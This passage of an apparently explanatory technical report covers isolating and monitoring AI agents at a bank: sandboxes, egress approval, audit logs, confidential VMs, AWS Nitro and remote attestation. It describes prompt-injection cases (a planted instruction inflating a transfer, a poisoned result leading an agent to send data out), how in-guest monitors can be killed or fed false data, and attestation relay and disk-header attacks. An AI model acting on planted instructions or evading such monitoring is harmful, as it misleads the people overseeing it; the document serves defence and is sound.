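4. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked, and confirms that the encrypted connection names the same server.

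If the host is not on the list, the signer decides first, and the request then waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The proxy looks up the name only after approval, because the lookup could leak data.

The guest never holds real passwords or keys, only placeholders. The proxy swaps in the real value in one header only, and only for named hosts. The agent's file changes come back as a patch, and the signer approves or rejects them file by file. If the signer stops responding, nothing runs or connects. At the end of the job, the operator can export the signed records, and anyone can check them offline for alterations.

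Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks on real hardware, and all passed in 28.5 seconds, including the image download and boot. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, covering decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. Box held one connection for approval and refused two. Ghosh also tested the code with large amounts of malformed input and found nine bugs, all now fixed. The worst could have sent a real secret to another site while the record named only the permitted host. Anthropic had a similar experience with Cowork, where the hypervisor held up but the custom proxy failed.

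The design worked in scripted tests, but Ghosh has not yet tested Box against a capable agent trying to escape or measured how much the signer slows each connection. This first version does not use Firecracker's jailer. In all the published runs, the signer ran under the same user account as the host program, so another process under that account could have forged records.

Other limits come from Box's design. If a script runs a hundred commands inside the guest, Box records only the command that started the script and whatever crossed an exit. Box also controls which hosts the agent may contact but not what it sends them, so the Cowork attacker's key would probably have got through. Box would have recorded the path and size of the upload, so the bank could at least have found it afterwards.

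### What the bank's monitoring cannot see

Banks commonly install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers to watch running programs for signs of attack, but it cannot monitor activity inside a virtual machine. Anthropic says that its customers' security teams asked why, and explains that Cowork appears to EDR software as a single opaque hypervisor process. Cloud sessions run outside the bank's computers, so EDR software installed on those computers cannot monitor them either.

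*Tracekit Box* argues against relying on a monitor inside the guest, because hostile code with full control of the guest could kill the monitor or feed it false information. Records made at the exits are harder to tamper with but contain less detail.

The alternative is to export logs by design. Cowork can send its events to a customer's log server through OpenTelemetry, an open standard, and by August 2026 Anthropic described these events as a real-time stream. They include whether a person approved each action, and a shared identifier links everything that followed from one prompt. The June version of Anthropic's *Monitoring* states that the exporter runs inside the virtual machine and that the egress filter silently drops its traffic unless the log server is on the allowlist. A bank that tightened its egress rules could therefore lose these logs without seeing an error.

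Coverage also changes quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic told customers that its Compliance API, which firms use to retrieve records, did not include Cowork activity, but by October Anthropic said that the API included this activity.

### What to record about a tool call

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a log entry should capture. The table shows what the main items would contain when the reconciliation agent files a correction for the returned £48,200 payment.

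| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The case number and the instruction the agent was working on |
| Authority | The credential used, whom the agent acted for, what it permitted and when it expired |
| Inputs | The supplier, account number, amount and country code |
| Output | The reply from the queue, and earlier results that shaped the proposal |
| Decision | The rule that allowed the call, and whether a person approved it |
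| Links | The remittance note, ledger query and script that led to the call |

Some schemes don't require logs to include an action's inputs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) criticises AIMS, a scheme for agents' permissions, because its seven minimum audit fields include the action but not details such as the recipient. If the agent picks the supplier in the wrong York, the mistake is in the recipient, so a log containing only "correction filed" would not show it.

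Cowork's exported events omit tool inputs by default. If the bank chooses to include them, Anthropic truncates any text longer than 512 characters, which would cut off most Python scripts. A hash of the whole script would let the bank prove later which version ran, if it kept a copy of the script elsewhere.

Outputs matter because they may contain the attack. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned result leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. To find the cause, an investigator needs the text the agent read just before making that call.

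A signature can show that nobody altered a log entry, but not that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes testing completeness against a record that the agent does not write. The bank already has such a record in the ledger's query log. Any query there without a matching entry in the agent's log points to a gap.

A full log also holds customers' names, account numbers and possibly working credentials, which makes it a target. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends redacting sensitive inputs and using storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The bank should redact credentials before it writes an entry, because it cannot remove them later.

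## How a trusted execution environment shuts out the machine's operator

The microVM and the egress rules restrict the agent, but the cloud operator's administrators can still copy the ledger token from the machine's memory. Providers try to prevent this with background checks and access audits. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that these measures are administrative and leave the hypervisor's access to memory intact. In a confidential VM, the processor blocks that access.

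### Launching a confidential VM

Suppose the bank moves the reconciliation agent into a confidential VM on a server with AMD chips. The operator's hypervisor still creates the virtual machine, but the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, does part of the work. It runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores. Software on the main cores cannot read the Secure Processor's internal state, even with the highest privileges.

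The Secure Processor generates a random encryption key for the new VM, so two VMs that start from the same image get different keys. It then loads the key into the memory controller, the part of the chip that moves data to and from memory. The hypervisor cannot use the hardware connection that carries the key. The key is 128 bits long on AMD's Milan server chips and 256 bits long on Genoa and later chips.

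While the hypervisor loads the VM's initial contents, the Secure Processor hashes them to produce the launch measurement. The operator handles those contents, so it can read or replace them. Replacing them would change the measurement, so the bank could detect it. The bank should therefore leave the ledger token out of the initial contents and send it only after checking the measurement.

### Memory, pages and registers

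The memory controller encrypts the agent's data as they leave the chip and decrypts them as they return, so the data are readable inside the chip, but an administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext.

On older chips, a hypervisor could infer parts of the data by watching for repeated patterns in encrypted memory, and Asad and colleagues cite practical attacks of this kind. On current chips, the guest can require "ciphertext hiding", which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory.

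Encryption also does not stop the hypervisor from moving pages (fixed-size blocks of memory) or replacing them with older copies. Suppose a clerk rejects the agent's proposed correction, and the agent records this in memory. A malicious hypervisor could save the encrypted page before the rejection and put it back afterwards, without reading any of the bank's data. The old page would decrypt correctly, and the agent would carry on as if the clerk had never rejected the correction.

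AMD protects the agent's memory with the Reverse Map Table, which records which VM owns each page of physical memory and where in that VM's memory the page belongs. The hardware checks the table during memory accesses. It blocks the hypervisor from writing to the agent's pages, and if the hypervisor substitutes or remaps a page, the guest gets a fault that it can catch. The hypervisor can still disrupt the agent, but it cannot change the agent's memory undetected.

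Registers, the small stores inside a core that hold the values it is working on, need separate protection. Those values may include part of a password or key. Whenever the guest needs something from the host, the core saves the guest's registers and switches to the hypervisor. The hypervisor can read all of an ordinary VM's registers, but under SEV-SNP the processor encrypts them before the switch, and the Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from writing to the saved copy. The hypervisor can see only that a switch happened and why.

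AMD added these protections in stages. The first version of SEV encrypted memory, SEV-ES added the registers, and SEV-SNP added the page checks.

Intel's TDX provides similar protection through the TDX module, software that Intel signs and that runs on the main cores in a processor mode reserved for it. The hypervisor must call the module to create a confidential VM, add a page to it or run it. The module keeps its own record of each page's owner and controls the address tables for the VM's private memory. It also protects the VM's registers when the VM pauses and measures its initial contents. A bank that chooses TDX therefore trusts Intel's chips and the TDX module instead of AMD's chips and firmware.

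The VM's memory key disappears at shutdown, leaving anything still in memory unreadable. This protects secrecy, but an agent that keeps notes on past cases needs them after a restart. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that preserving data across restarts requires a separate, long-lived secret. The bank has to encrypt the agent's disk with that secret, store the secret elsewhere, and release it to each new VM that passes attestation.

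### What the operator can still see and do

The hardware protects only the processor and the VM's memory. Disks and network equipment belong to the operator, so the VM must encrypt data in software before sending it to them. If the agent writes a ledger extract to an unencrypted disk, the operator can read it. The operator also controls the devices presented to the VM, and could return an old copy of an encrypted disk. Disk encryption alone may not reveal that the copy is out of date.

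The model provider can still read the payment details in each prompt, so the bank would need the model to run in a protected environment too.

The hypervisor can still withhold processor time from the VM or shut it down, so Asad and colleagues advise firms that need availability to get it from redundancy or service agreements. Some side channels also remain, because the operator can observe the timing of the VM's activity and the VM shares caches and other parts of the processor with the hypervisor.

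A trusted execution environment also doesn't protect against software flaws inside the VM. If the agent's kernel has a bug, an attacker can exploit it by sending a malicious file through a legitimate channel, as on any other Linux machine.

The bank still has to trust AMD for the chip's design and manufacture, the Secure Processor's firmware, the root keys and the certificates. Asad and colleagues describe this as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. But the bank must also trust whoever houses the server not to physically attack the running hardware, for instance by attaching a device to the memory bus. In a public cloud, that is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor, so the bank still relies on the provider for physical security even though it doesn't trust the provider's software administrators.

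### AWS Nitro

Amazon takes another approach with Nitro, the hardware and software beneath its rented virtual machines, which AWS calls instances. Since 2017, AWS has moved networking and storage off the main processor onto separate computers in the same enclosure, leaving a very small hypervisor. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes an interview in which Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, described that hypervisor as "software that only splits up the CPU and memory".

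AWS's main claim is that no mechanism exists for its operators to access a customer's instance. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, even the most privileged staff must use authenticated, audited interfaces that cannot reach customers' workloads. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that different customers' instances never share the caches closest to the CPU cores.

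Some of this has outside support. The security firm NCC Group examined AWS's claims about operator access, and AWS published the results. AWS (2026) also includes the restrictions in its service terms, so a bank has a contractual claim if AWS breaks them.

AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand a malicious hypervisor, whereas Nitro's isolation depends on the hypervisor being sound and on AWS running the one it describes. If AWS's account is accurate, Nitro addresses the risk of a dishonest or careless employee at the provider. It offers much less to a bank that does not want to depend on AWS as a company. AWS also rents instances with SEV-SNP, so a customer can get AMD's protection without changing providers.

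### Nitro Enclaves

Nitro can also protect part of a customer's instance from the customer's own administrators. QEMU's *AWS Nitro Enclaves* describes a Nitro Enclave as an isolated virtual machine that takes its processors and memory from a "parent" instance. The hypervisor then blocks the parent from accessing that memory, so even a user with full control of the parent cannot read the enclave's data.

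The enclave has no network connection, lasting storage or remote login, and it communicates only with the parent instance over a local channel. One parent can have up to four enclaves. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, the parent needs at least four virtual processors on Intel or AMD machines and at least two on Graviton, Amazon's own ARM chips. There is no extra charge, but the parent gives up the processors and memory the enclave uses.

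The Nitro Hypervisor proves what software the enclave contains by signing a document with hashes of that software. KMS, AWS's key management service, can check the document before it releases data to the enclave. The bank could use an enclave to hold the ledger token and sign requests for the agent, so the token never enters the agent's memory.

The parent remains a threat because it carries all of the enclave's traffic. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) identifies it as a route of attack and advises developers to be careful with randomness, timekeeping and messages on the local channel. On Kubernetes, every pod on a machine with an enclave can communicate with that enclave, according to *AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2025). If the enclave signs requests for the reconciliation agent, it must therefore check who is asking for each signature, or a compromised pod on the same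 machine could get signatures too.

### Nitro Sandboxes and their two modes

Enclaves suit small, specialised programs. On 9 November 2026, AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes, which apply the same isolation to ordinary containers. AWS says the product gives each container the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that each workload gets its own Firecracker microVM and kernel.

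The bank turns the feature on with one line in a pod's configuration. The sandbox takes resources from the parent instance but runs beside it, directly on the Nitro hypervisor. With Kata Containers on Amazon's Kubernetes service, banks needed whole physical servers to run microVMs. This design removes that requirement and also avoids nested virtualisation, the feature involved in November's KVM flaw.

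The one line selects a mode:

- `isolated-sandbox` trusts the node, which is the machine that hosts the pods, and distrusts the code in the container. It protects the node and neighbouring pods from that code.
- `confidential-sandbox` also keeps the node's administrators out of the sandbox's memory, and lets KMS withhold decryption keys until it has checked the sandbox's software.

Isolated mode would suit the agent's Python script, because the script holds no secrets beyond the rows it has received and the bank mainly wants to stop it from harming anything else. The part of the agent that holds the ledger token would benefit more from confidential mode, because members of the bank's own platform team may have full control of the node. If one of them replaced the agent's software with an altered version, the new hash would not match, and KMS would refuse to release the key.

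Cross (2026), in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*, writes that confidential mode treats the "machine operator" as untrusted. That phrase could mislead a bank, since Vaughan-Nichols instead names host administrators as the untrusted party. Confidential mode stops the bank's administrators from reading the agent's memory, but the bank still has to trust AWS, which signs the evidence, operates KMS and runs the hypervisor that enforces the boundary.

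Cross also reports that standard Kubernetes commands keep working, including `exec`, which opens a command line inside a running container, but does not say whether this differs between the two modes. An administrator who could use `exec` in a confidential sandbox could reach its data from inside, without having to read its memory from outside. A bank should test whether `exec` works in the confidential mode before relying on that mode.

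AWS does not charge extra for Nitro Sandboxes and claims they run at near-native speed. InfoQ lists some limits: a sandbox cannot use a graphics processor directly, an instance can have at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and sandboxes get half the computing power on instances whose cores run two threads each. An instance with 16 virtual processors could hold at most 80 sandboxes. For heavy computation on a two-thread machine, the bank might have to rent twice as many processors to do the same work.

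Vaughan-Nichols argues that customers can trust the product because Nitro has been used in production for almost ten years. That record is relevant to the hypervisor, but less relevant to the software that creates the sandboxes and connects them to Kubernetes, because that software had been public for about a week when the article appeared.

### What AWS has proved about its hypervisor

Every Nitro design depends on the hypervisor, so its reliability matters to the bank. AWS's strongest evidence of that reliability is the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component within the hypervisor. All access to a virtual machine's memory, registers and devices goes through this component, which accepts only a narrow set of requests from the rest of the hypervisor. A bug elsewhere in the hypervisor should therefore not be able to expose a customer's data.

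AWS has formally verified the engine, which means that it has mathematical proofs about the code covering every possible input, where testing covers only some. Saidi lists what the proofs establish:

- Nobody without authority can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified request does exactly what its specification requires.
- The code never hits a runtime error.
- The code never makes a memory mistake, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

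These are strong results, and few commercial hypervisors have anything comparable. But the proofs cover the requests that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and AWS has not yet extended them to all of the engine's other security-relevant parts. They assume that the hardware works and that the Rust compiler translates the engine's code correctly. They do not cover the rest of the hypervisor, the network and storage cards, or the Kubernetes software that launches a sandbox. Saidi's description of Nitro as the "first formally verified cloud hypervisor" is therefore broader than what the proofs cover.

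A proof about source code also cannot show which code a particular server is running. The bank relies on AWS's deployment process or on attestation to establish that. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until third parties have inspected them, customers have to trust AWS's account of the result.

The engine is available on instances with Graviton5 processors. A bank that runs sandboxes on Intel or AMD instances would get the Nitro boundary without the verified component.

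### Confidential Containers

The open-source Confidential Containers project puts each pod in a confidential VM instead of the ordinary VM that Kata Containers uses. Lee (2026) introduces Tobin Feldman-Fitzthum's explanation of how this isolates a workload from the cloud provider and from the Kubernetes control plane, the software that tells each machine what to run.

Encrypted memory alone does not shut out the Kubernetes control plane, which normally determines which containers start and can run commands inside them. In Confidential Containers, a small program inside the VM fetches and unpacks the container image, so the host never handles the unencrypted files. The program can also enforce a policy set by the workload's owner that blocks unwanted commands such as `exec`.

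The combination also limits the damage when a hypervisor fails. If another customer's code escapes through a KVM bug and takes over the host, it can read the memory of every ordinary microVM there but, as Asad and colleagues explain, not that of a confidential VM. Given the KVM flaws of 2026, even a bank that trusts its cloud provider completely might want this protection.

Commercial support is recent. *Fortanix Brings Confidential Computing to Kubernetes Pods* (Blake, 2026) reports that the security company Fortanix added Confidential Containers to its AI platform on 19 October 2026, using both TDX and SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's *Platform Support* describes an early-access version for containers that use a graphics processor. This version supports only SEV-SNP and one graphics processor per container.

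### Omega: many agents in one confidential VM

Giving each agent its own confidential VM slows startup and disk access, and limits how many agents a server can run. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports a start time of about 18 seconds for a confidential VM, compared with 6.5 seconds for an ordinary one. Both ran a full Ubuntu system under QEMU, so a smaller guest would probably start faster. Confidential VMs also completed 28% fewer random disk reads per second and 16% fewer writes, and SEV-SNP allows only about 500 of them on a server.

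Bodea and colleagues, mostly at the Technical University of Munich, built Omega to avoid this overhead by putting many agents in a single confidential VM. A hostile agent would then share the VM with the others, so Omega separates them using an SEV-SNP feature that divides a confidential VM into privilege levels. The Reverse Map Table stores what each level may access, and the processor enforces it.

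| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the most privileged | A trusted monitor | Sets the other levels' permissions and measures the software that starts |
| 1 | The agent platform and orchestrator | Starts agents, carries their messages, enforces policy and keeps the log |
| 2 | The agents and the language model | Each has its own memory and no direct access to disk or network |

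To call a tool, an agent must send a request to the orchestrator, which checks it against a policy that the agent cannot alter. A policy can name the permitted tools, restrict their inputs, cap the number of calls, or require a person's approval. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to transfer $125, but the agent also receives a planted instruction to add 1,000 to the amount. The policy holds the transfer until the user consents, which works only if the user reads the amount.

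Omega also detects when the operator restores an old copy of the disk. It encrypts each log entry and adds a number from a trusted counter that only goes up, so the numbers on an old copy will not match the counter.

Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype of Omega on web tasks such as order management and data analysis, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a protected graphics processor. Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second, roughly 180 times faster than a confidential VM. Compared with giving each agent a confidential VM, Omega ran each step of a task 5% to 20% faster and used about a tenth as much memory. It used only 1.54 GiB more memory than containers.

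Omega was 7% slower per step than unprotected VMs and 36% slower than unprotected containers. The container figure is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that Omega "matches the performance of non-confidential deployments". Some of the gap comes from protection for the graphics processor, which was off in the unprotected systems. The timings leave out the work of measuring software. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and an agent 1.6, though Omega can reuse most of those results.

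In a simulation of 10,000 agents on 64 servers, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 38 seconds for an agent when each agent had its own confidential VM, over 20 times the wait with containers. Omega's delays were close to those of containers. Start-up delays would matter much less for a bank with a handful of long-running agents.

The largest reservation is that the prototype does not yet implement the privilege levels, so nobody has tested whether they would hold against a hostile agent. The performance figures also exclude them. Bodea and colleagues plausibly estimate that the levels would add at most 0.03% to a task's duration, because each switch takes about a hundredth of a millisecond and agents switch rarely.

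Even in the full design, all the agents run at level 2. The platform, which is built on Linux in the prototype, separates them with ordinary memory tables. A flaw in the platform could expose every agent in the VM, the same weakness that makes containers poorly suited to unreviewed code. The bank could reasonably put several of its own agents in one Omega VM, but it should run the scripts they write in separate microVMs.

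### The designs compared

In the table, the trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Every design also depends on the processor.

| Design | Main parts of the TCB | Party it excludes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker microVM | Firecracker, KVM and the host's administrators | The code inside | Under 5 MB of extra memory and about an eighth of a second to boot |
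| Confidential VM (SEV-SNP or TDX) | The chip maker's firmware and keys, and all software in the VM | The cloud operator's administrators and other tenants | About 18 seconds to boot and slower disks in the tests by Bodea and colleagues |
| Nitro Enclave | AWS's hardware and hypervisor, and the enclave's software | Anyone who controls the parent instance | No direct network or lasting storage; the parent loses processors and memory |
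| Nitro Sandbox, isolated mode | AWS's hardware and hypervisor, and the node | The code inside | At most five per virtual processor, and half the computing power on two-thread cores |
| Nitro Sandbox, confidential mode | AWS's hardware, hypervisor and key service, and the sandbox's software | The code inside and the node's administrators | As for isolated mode, plus the work of setting up key release |
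| Confidential Containers | For secrecy, the chip maker's firmware and the VM's software; for confinement, the hypervisor | The cloud operator, the Kubernetes control plane and the code inside | One confidential VM for each pod |
| Omega (research prototype) | The chip makers' firmware, and Omega's monitor, platform and orchestrator | The cloud operator and, once the privilege levels exist, hostile agents | 36% slower per step than containers, and 1.54 GiB more memory |

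## How remote attestation works and what it proves

A confidential VM keeps the operator's administrators out of the agent's memory, but the bank can't tell from normal use whether the machine it rents is a confidential VM. The operator could start the bank's disk image as an ordinary virtual machine, or start an altered image, and either would answer the bank's requests normally. Remote attestation lets the bank check the type of VM and the image before it sends the ledger token.

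### Who does what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published a common vocabulary for these checks in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues). The RFC names the roles but does not specify which organisation fills each one.

| Role | Job | In the reconciliation example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The confidential VM that runs the agent, with AMD's Secure Processor |
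| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A service on the bank's own machines |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The bank's service that holds the ledger token |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | AMD, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The bank's software build team |

The choice of verifier matters most, because the relying party has to trust the verifier's result. If the cloud operator ran the verifier, it would be vouching for its own machine, and the bank would again have to trust the operator, which it wanted to avoid.

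Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the background-check model, the VM sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, the VM sends its evidence directly to the verifier and gets a signed result that it can present to several services. The passport model would suit an agent that calls a ledger, a clerk's queue and an archive, since the verifier checks the evidence once and the three services need to recognise only the verifier's signature. However, each service then acts on a result that is minutes or hours old.

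### One check, step by step

With an AMD machine and the background-check model, a check could go as follows:

1. The bank generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and sends it to the VM.
2. The VM creates a new pair of keys for a TLS connection. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and passes the hash to the Secure Processor.
3. The Secure Processor puts the hash in a report with the launch measurement, the firmware versions and the VM's settings, and signs it. The report is about one kilobyte long.
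4. The VM sends the report and the public key to the bank, which hands them to its verifier.
5. The verifier fetches the chip's certificate from AMD, follows the signatures up to AMD's root key and checks that AMD has not revoked the certificate.
6. It uses the chip's public key to check the signature on the report.
7. It recomputes the hash from the nonce and the public key and compares it with the one in the report.
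8. It compares the debug flag, the firmware version and the measurement with the bank's policy.
9. It sends its verdict to the relying party, which releases the ledger token only if every check has passed.

The certificate chain has three levels. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and that key certifies a key specific to one chip and firmware version. The chip derives its key from secrets AMD fused into it during manufacture. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of AMD's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could substitute a fake one during a download.

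The verifier needs to set a minimum firmware version because old firmware may have known flaws, some of which have let researchers forge reports. A report lists several firmware versions, which can differ. After an update, a chip may run the new firmware but keep signing with the key for the old version until AMD has made the new certificates available. Asad and colleagues recommend applying the minimum to the signing key's version.

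The debug flag is easy to overlook. AMD lets developers start a VM in debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read the VM's memory. Such a VM can run exactly the expected software on genuine hardware, so its report can pass steps 5 to 7. Only a verifier that checks the debug flag will reject it.

### How many files become one measurement

A measurement has to cover many files in a fixed amount of space. The usual method keeps a single value, called a register, and updates it each time the machine loads something:

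new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function, "measurement" is the hash of the item being loaded, and || joins two values end to end. Software can add to the register this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice.

In a simplified example, every measurement has three digits, the register starts at 000, and H is the remainder after division by 997. The machine loads boot firmware, then a kernel, then a disk image that contains the agent. In the last two columns, an administrator has altered the kernel so that it copies the ledger token to an unencrypted disk.

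| Item loaded | Measurement | Register | Measurement, altered kernel | Register, altered kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | 214 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Kernel | 530 | 175 | 046 | 688 |
| Disk image with the agent | 871 | 399 | 871 | 941 |

The kernel's row comes from joining 214 and 530 into 214530 and dividing by 997, which leaves a remainder of 175. The bank expects a final value of 399. The altered kernel gives 941, even though the firmware and the agent are unchanged. Changing the load order also changes the final value, which would be 084 if the unaltered kernel were loaded last.

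The toy function is easy to cheat, because loading one more file with a measurement of 567 would bring 941 back to 399. AMD uses SHA-384, which has a 384-bit output, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a file that would restore an earlier output.

On AMD machines, the Secure Processor updates the launch measurement once for each page of the VM's initial memory. Each update covers the page's contents, address, type and permissions, so loading the same code at a different address produces a different measurement. Asad and colleagues explain that the measurement in a typical launch covers the boot firmware, the kernel, a small initial file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's starting state. It excludes anything the VM loads later, such as disks and downloaded code.

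To cover software that loads later, each layer must measure the next one before starting it, forming a chain. For example, the measured command line can contain a hash of the main disk. The kernel can then check each block against that hash as it reads the disk, so one short value covers gigabytes of software.

A Python script that the model writes overnight cannot be in the launch measurement. The bank could hash each script and add the hash to a register that accepts updates after launch. Intel TDX provides such registers, and a virtual security chip can provide them on AMD machines. But the build team cannot predict the hash of a script that does not exist yet, so the register would record which scripts ran but would be of little use in deciding whether to trust them.

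### Old reports

A report's signature does not expire, so without the nonce an operator could save a report from a healthy machine and present it after the machine had changed. In *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, Sardar (2026) insists that the nonce must come from the remote side, because an attester that picks its own nonce can prepare reports in advance.

Timestamps are an alternative to nonces, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to rely on an external one, which the operator may control. A trusted service could instead send the same identifier to every VM and verifier at intervals. A bank with thousands of agents would then not have to store a nonce for each, but a report could be as old as the interval.

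A nonce shows only that the report was signed recently. The launch measurement inside the report dates from when the VM started, which may be weeks earlier. The firmware can also change just after the check. A bank with long-running agents should therefore repeat the check and decide in advance how old a result it will accept.

### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

Step 2 put the connection's public key in the report as well as the nonce. If the report contained only the nonce, an attacker who controls part of the network, as the cloud operator does, could relay a report from another machine:

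1. The bank opens an encrypted connection to what it takes for the agent's VM, and sends a nonce.
2. The connection actually ends at the attacker's machine, which passes the nonce to the genuine VM.
3. The genuine VM returns a genuine report that contains the nonce.
4. The attacker forwards the report. The signature, nonce, firmware and measurement are all correct, so the bank sends the ledger token, and the attacker reads it.

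This attack requires no forgery. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a valid TLS identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. If the attestation report contains the public key, the attacker cannot complete the connection, because only the genuine VM has the matching private key.

That protection fails if the private key leaks. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines seven ways of tying a report to a TLS connection during its setup. These include a nonce alone, the server's public key alone, and the combination of the two in the steps above. The paper uses ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to prove all seven insecure against an attacker who obtains the VM's private key. The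 attacker gets a genuine report from the VM and uses the stolen key to finish the connection with the bank.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697* describes such a flaw in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both AMD and Intel machines. Other developers accepted the findings too. The Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation was archived in July 2026 after its developers learned it was vulnerable, and the company Privasys moved its software to another method in September. Sardar and colleagues listed Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, as still vulnerable in early September, but OffSeq's notice on CVE-2026-100835 (2026), published later that month, listed only versions older than 1.16.0 as affected. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the problem also affects Meta's Private Processing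 system for WhatsApp.

The risk this poses to the bank depends on how easily the private key can leak. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, if the TEE and its software work as intended, an attacker would need physical access to the machine. In a July talk to the IETF, Sardar (2026) named easier routes: a bug in the VM's software, or a key supplied from outside while the VM is running. The draft by Sardar and colleagues also lists weak random numbers, including those a VM produces after being cloned or rolled back. A bank that starts VMs from snapshots would have to rule out this last problem. A VM that generates its own key after each start and never exports it is much less exposed, but a software bug could still leak the key.

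As a remedy, Sardar and colleagues propose attesting after the connection is established. Both ends then share a secret unique to that connection, and the report can include a value derived from it. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the bank and the VM, so the VM's report would match the attacker's connection to the VM and fail the bank's check, even if the attacker had stolen the private key. In April 2026, Sardar knew of no attack on this method, but a formal proof of its security was still in progress.

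*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* presents TLSLatch, which adds attestation for each connection without changing the application, its TLS library or its certificates. The tests used a confidential VM on chips from the Chinese maker Hygon, so a bank using AMD or Intel hardware would have to repeat them.

AMD's certificate shows that a chip is genuine, but not where it is or who owns it. Birkholz and colleagues compare the problem to an office network that should admit the company's own laptops, but not every healthy laptop of the same make. A bank could keep a list of permitted chips, because AMD's reports can include a chip identifier. However, AMD also offers cloud providers a signing key that leaves the identifier out, and a bank whose provider uses that key could not use a list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own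 machines alongside the manufacturer.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

The verifier in the toy example accepted 399 because the build team had given it that number as the expected value. If the number came from a software supplier instead, a match would show only that the VM was running the file the supplier had named.

To learn more, someone has to connect the measurement to source code that people can read. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. An independent reviewer can then read the source, compile it and calculate the measurement that the VM should report. For AMD machines, `sev-snp-measure` calculates it from the boot firmware, kernel, initial file system, command line and number of virtual processors.

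Small differences in the build can stop outsiders from reproducing the measurement from source code. A date that the compiler writes into the program, or a library whose version isn't fixed, changes the file and therefore the measurement. Trail of Bits has said that reproducible builds were difficult for SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting part of a program, and that there was no convenient and robust solution. If the source is closed, outsiders cannot rebuild the program at all, and attestation shows only that a particular file is running, not that it does what its maker claims.

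Even with a reproducible build, a supplier could publish clean source code and quietly send one bank a different version with its own "expected" measurement. A public transparency log makes this harder. Anyone can read its list of releases, and its operator can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. Web browsers already use such logs to catch certificates that an authority should not have issued.

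The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels, so the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

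A bank could refuse any measurement that lacks such a proof. A supplier that wanted to give the bank a doctored version would then have to list that version publicly, where other customers could ask what it was for. This helps only if somebody reads the log. Outside parties also have to compare the roots they receive, in case the operator shows different versions of the log to different people. For software the bank writes itself, a private log with a copy in the audit department would serve much the same purpose.

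Some firms may prefer to approve a signer instead of a list of measurements. On AMD hardware, the VM's owner can supply an Identity Block before launch, which is a signed statement of the expected measurement and settings. If the VM does not match the statement, the Secure Processor will not start it, so altered software never runs. The verifier can then accept any VM that an approved key has authorised, without needing a new measurement for every release. However, anyone who steals that key can approve any software.

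### The disk header that nobody measured

In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* disclosed that an operator could read and alter the supposedly encrypted disks of eight confidential computing systems, even when their measurements were correct.

All eight used LUKS2, the standard format for disk encryption on Linux. A LUKS2 disk begins with a header that specifies the cipher and holds the disk's key, which is encrypted with a password. The header has to be readable before the VM can unlock the disk, and it is on storage that the operator controls. The header can specify `cipher_null-ecb`, a cipher that leaves data unchanged.

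If the reconciliation agent kept its notes on such a disk, the attack would go as follows:

1. While the VM is off, the operator edits the header so that it names the null cipher.
2. The VM starts with the right software, and its report passes every check.
3. The VM opens the disk with its secret password. The disk tool follows the header and gives no error.
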